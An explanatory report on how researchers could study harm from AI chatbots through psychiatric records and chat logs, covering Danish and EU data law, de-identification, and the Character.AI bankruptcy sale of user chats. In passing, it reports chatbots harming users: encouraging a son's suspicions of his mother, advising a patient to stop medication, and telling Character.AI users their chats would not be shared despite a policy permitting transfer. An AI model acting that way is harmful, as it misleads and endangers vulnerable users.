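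The Central Denmark Region's legal office approved the Danish search of psychiatric notes for mentions of chatbots and waived consent under section 46 of the Danish Health Care Act. Denmark also exempts studies based only on health records from ethics committee approval. The researchers could therefore include all 53,974 patients. Requiring consent would have meant contacting tens of thousands of people to find the 126 whose notes mentioned a chatbot, and patients with paranoia might have been among the least likely to agree.

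The researchers could access the records, but they had to withhold counts below five and could not describe individual cases in detail. Danish law also prevents them from sharing the data, so other psychiatrists cannot reread the notes to see whether they would classify the same 38 patients as potentially harmed. This is a loss because the classification relied on judgement.

Hiding small counts can also conceal a pattern. Suppose each of Denmark's five regions searched its own notes and found four patients with mania linked to chatbots. Every region would report "fewer than 5", and the reports would not show that the country had 20 such patients.

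The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, should make work across regions and countries easier. Its rules on secondary use (the use of health data for purposes other than a patient's care) mostly apply from 26 March 2029, and from March 2031 for some categories, such as genetic data. Researchers will apply to a national body for a permit and analyse the data in a secure computer system, from which they can download only anonymous results. The regulation bans using the data to set someone's insurance terms or to advertise to them.

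Patients will be able to opt out of secondary use of their records, though countries can make exceptions for some public purposes. If people with paranoid delusions opt out more often, the data will underrepresent one of the groups most relevant to studying harm from chatbots.

The regulation also covers data from wellness apps, but only if the maker intends the software for health purposes. A general-purpose chatbot would probably fall outside this definition, as it does under medical device law. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI describes as designed for health and wellness, is more likely to qualify.

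In the United States, HIPAA protects health information for 50 years after a person's death. The EU's GDPR does not cover dead people, but member states can set their own rules. Denmark, for example, extends protection for ten years after death. A study of suicides in several countries would therefore need separate legal advice in each, even if it used the same search terms everywhere.

### Why free text is hard to de-identify

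Names are easy to remove from a database when they have their own column, but in a doctor's notes they can appear anywhere, as can other identifying details such as nicknames, workplaces and pets' names. If each of the 10.7 million Danish notes contained five such details, software that removed 99% of them would leave more than 500,000.

The events described in a note can identify a person even when the name is removed. If a note described a harbour pilot who lost his job after announcing on the radio that ChatGPT had made him a prophet, people at the port would know who he was. An editor could replace "harbour pilot" with "transport worker" and leave out the radio, but each change would make the note less useful to a reviewer.

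De-identification software can also remove the evidence that researchers want. A program trained to delete people's names may well delete "Claude", so a search of the cleaned notes would miss patients who used Anthropic's chatbot. Hospitals should search for product names before they de-identify the text, or configure the software to keep those names.

Alternatively, researchers can have their analysis run where the records are held. OpenSAFELY, a system run by the University of Oxford, lets approved researchers write programs using made-up records. The system then runs these programs on family doctors' records covering most of England's population, and staff check the results before releasing them. The data is coded and excludes free text, so researchers could not find cases where a doctor mentioned a chatbot only in a note. OpenSAFELY would be more useful for checking whether psychiatric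 diagnoses rose after a new model came out.

A federated network organised like the FDA's Sentinel could handle free text by having each hospital search its own notes. Staff at every hospital would need training in the same case definition, because no central team could read all the notes.

Such a network can also add up small counts without revealing them. Suppose the first of the five Danish regions picks a secret random number, say 731, adds its own four cases and passes 735 to the second. Each of the other regions adds its four cases in turn, and the last returns 751 to the first, which subtracts 731 and announces a total of 20. No region sees another's count. Two regions can still work out the count of a region between them by comparing the numbers they passed and received, but more elaborate versions of the method prevent this.

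### Who can obtain a conversation

Researchers with full access to hospital records would still not see what a chatbot wrote. The easiest way to get it is from the user. In the EU, the GDPR entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, normally within a month. The United States has no general federal equivalent, but some states have similar laws. ChatGPT also lets users export their chats.

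DeVerna and colleagues propose a right for users to access their health conversations with AI systems, so they can reconstruct a harmful exchange and show it to a clinician. They also propose requiring companies to disclose which health conversations they flag internally. These are good proposals, but a right of access cannot recover a chat that the user deleted. It also might not help someone harmed through another person's account, such as the mother whose son's chatbot encouraged his suspicions about her.

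Hospitals could start without a new law by asking patients whether they want to download and share their chats. A patient may be unable to give valid consent during a psychotic episode, so staff would have to wait until the patient is well enough to decide. In the meantime, staff could advise the family not to delete anything.

Outsiders who want a user's chats without the user's help usually have to go through a court or the police. The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that store people's messages from giving the contents to private parties without consent. It is unclear how far the Act covers chatbots. Police can seek a warrant, and people who sue a developer can ask a court to order it to produce relevant chats.

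Lawsuits can force AI companies to disclose user conversations on a large scale. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news publishers that were suing it over copyright. Health researchers have no comparable way to compel access.

DeVerna and colleagues want independent researchers to have direct and continuing access to deployed AI systems. They note that the EU already requires very large online platforms to give researchers access, but that companies have fallen well short of complying. They acknowledge that more transparency exposes more sensitive data, so the rules must specify who gets access, to what, and with what protections.

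### The sale of Character.AI's chats

A company can also acquire conversations by buying the developer. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its assets up for sale. According to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026), the assets included saved chats from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

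Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that the chats include discussions of self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with characters presented as therapists or physicians. The company would also hand over IP addresses and the risk scores it gave to flagged users. Those scores could be especially valuable for surveillance, because investigators could check whether the highest-scoring users later came to harm, but someone with bad intentions could use them as a list of vulnerable people.

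Character.AI users had reason to think their chats would stay private. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, describes a court filing by the US Trustee, the Justice Department's office for overseeing bankruptcies. When users asked whether their conversations were private, the chatbot answered that it would not share them without explicit permission. However, the company's privacy policy allowed it to transfer personal information if the business was sold. The US Trustee called the policy "ambiguous".

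Nguyen (2026), in *Keeping Kids Safe*, reports that the court ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman to advise it on the sale. The 42 attorneys general still objected that the buyer would not have to follow the existing privacy policy and could resell the data. An early version of the contract gives their concerns some support. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that the seller's privacy promises would lapse when the sale closed, and that the buyer had not committed to any privacy or safety rules after that.

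In December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs, a firm formed the previous month, had won the main auction with a bid of more than $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) describes the deal as the sale of a working platform, not of user data to a data buyer. User information will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. Under-18s' accounts and data will not transfer. The sale still needs court approval, with hearings scheduled for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects it to close around the end of the month.

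Keeping the platform running helps investigators because adults who were harmed may still be able to download their chats. Excluding minors protects their privacy, but the announcement does not explain what will happen to their conversations. Destroying those conversations could remove evidence about the group at the centre of many concerns about the company. If a teenager registered as an adult, their chats might still be transferred.

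Unless the court sets conditions, a buyer could have more access to users' chats than a coroner investigating a user's death. The court could require the buyer to keep existing privacy promises, honour deletion requests and give users a copy of their chats. It could also have an independent custodian hold the minors' conversations until related lawsuits and investigations end, and prohibit any commercial use of them.

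TechSpot warns that other AI companies with large stores of conversations could fail, and that bankruptcy law will treat those archives as property unless courts or regulators decide otherwise. Hospital records can also change hands, but a new owner that provides care generally has to follow HIPAA. A company that acquires chatbot users' conversations about their health has no equivalent duty.

### What patients could lose

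Wider surveillance could make patients less willing to disclose their chatbot use. Many already keep it to themselves, and someone who learns that the hospital searches its notes for "ChatGPT" may deny using it when a nurse asks. This would make the data less accurate. It would also harm patients' care, because a doctor who doesn't know that a chatbot advised a patient to stop a medicine cannot correct the advice.

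A drop in disclosure could also produce a misleading trend. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients tell staff that they use a chatbot, but only 25 say so after a news story about hospital searches. Analysts might conclude that use had fallen by more than a third when patients had only become less willing to report it. No study appears to have measured this effect for chatbots.

Patients also have reason to worry about who else might read their records. Under a court order, HIPAA allows hospitals to release only the information that the order expressly authorises. Hospitals can also respond to a lawyer's subpoena without a court order if the patient has received notice or the lawyer has sought a protective order limiting how the records are used. Police can obtain records through various legal procedures. A note that a mother asked a chatbot about suicide methods could therefore be disclosed in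 a custody dispute, even if she asked only once, two years earlier, and then sought help.

If someone sues a chatbot company and claims that the chatbot damaged their mental health, the company's lawyers can usually ask for their psychiatric records, including parts they would rather keep private. Some people may decide not to sue for this reason.

The best reply is that a search of existing notes requires nothing new from patients, and its output can be limited to little more than a table of counts. The note about the mother already exists, and a lawyer could seek it whether or not anyone studies chatbots. Refusing to search is also risky, because a harmful product could stay in use while the evidence goes unread in hospital files.

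That reply is much weaker when surveillance adds new information to the records. A standard question about AI use puts a sensitive answer in the files of thousands of patients, most of whom have come to no harm. Linking those files to patients' chats with AI would reveal far more, including secrets about friends and relatives who never agreed to take part.

In the United States, a certificate of confidentiality generally protects researchers from having to disclose identifiable data in court, and federal health research funding often comes with one automatically. The certificate covers the researchers' copy of a record but not the original note in the hospital's files. Addiction records have stronger protection because Part 2 generally bars their use against a patient in legal proceedings without consent or a special court order. Lawmakers could extend a similar rule to answers about AI use.

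Hospitals can justify searching existing notes without individual consent if the work stays inside the hospital and they release only counts. They should ask permission before collecting anyone's chats, and tell patients plainly why staff are asking about AI and who will be able to see the answer.
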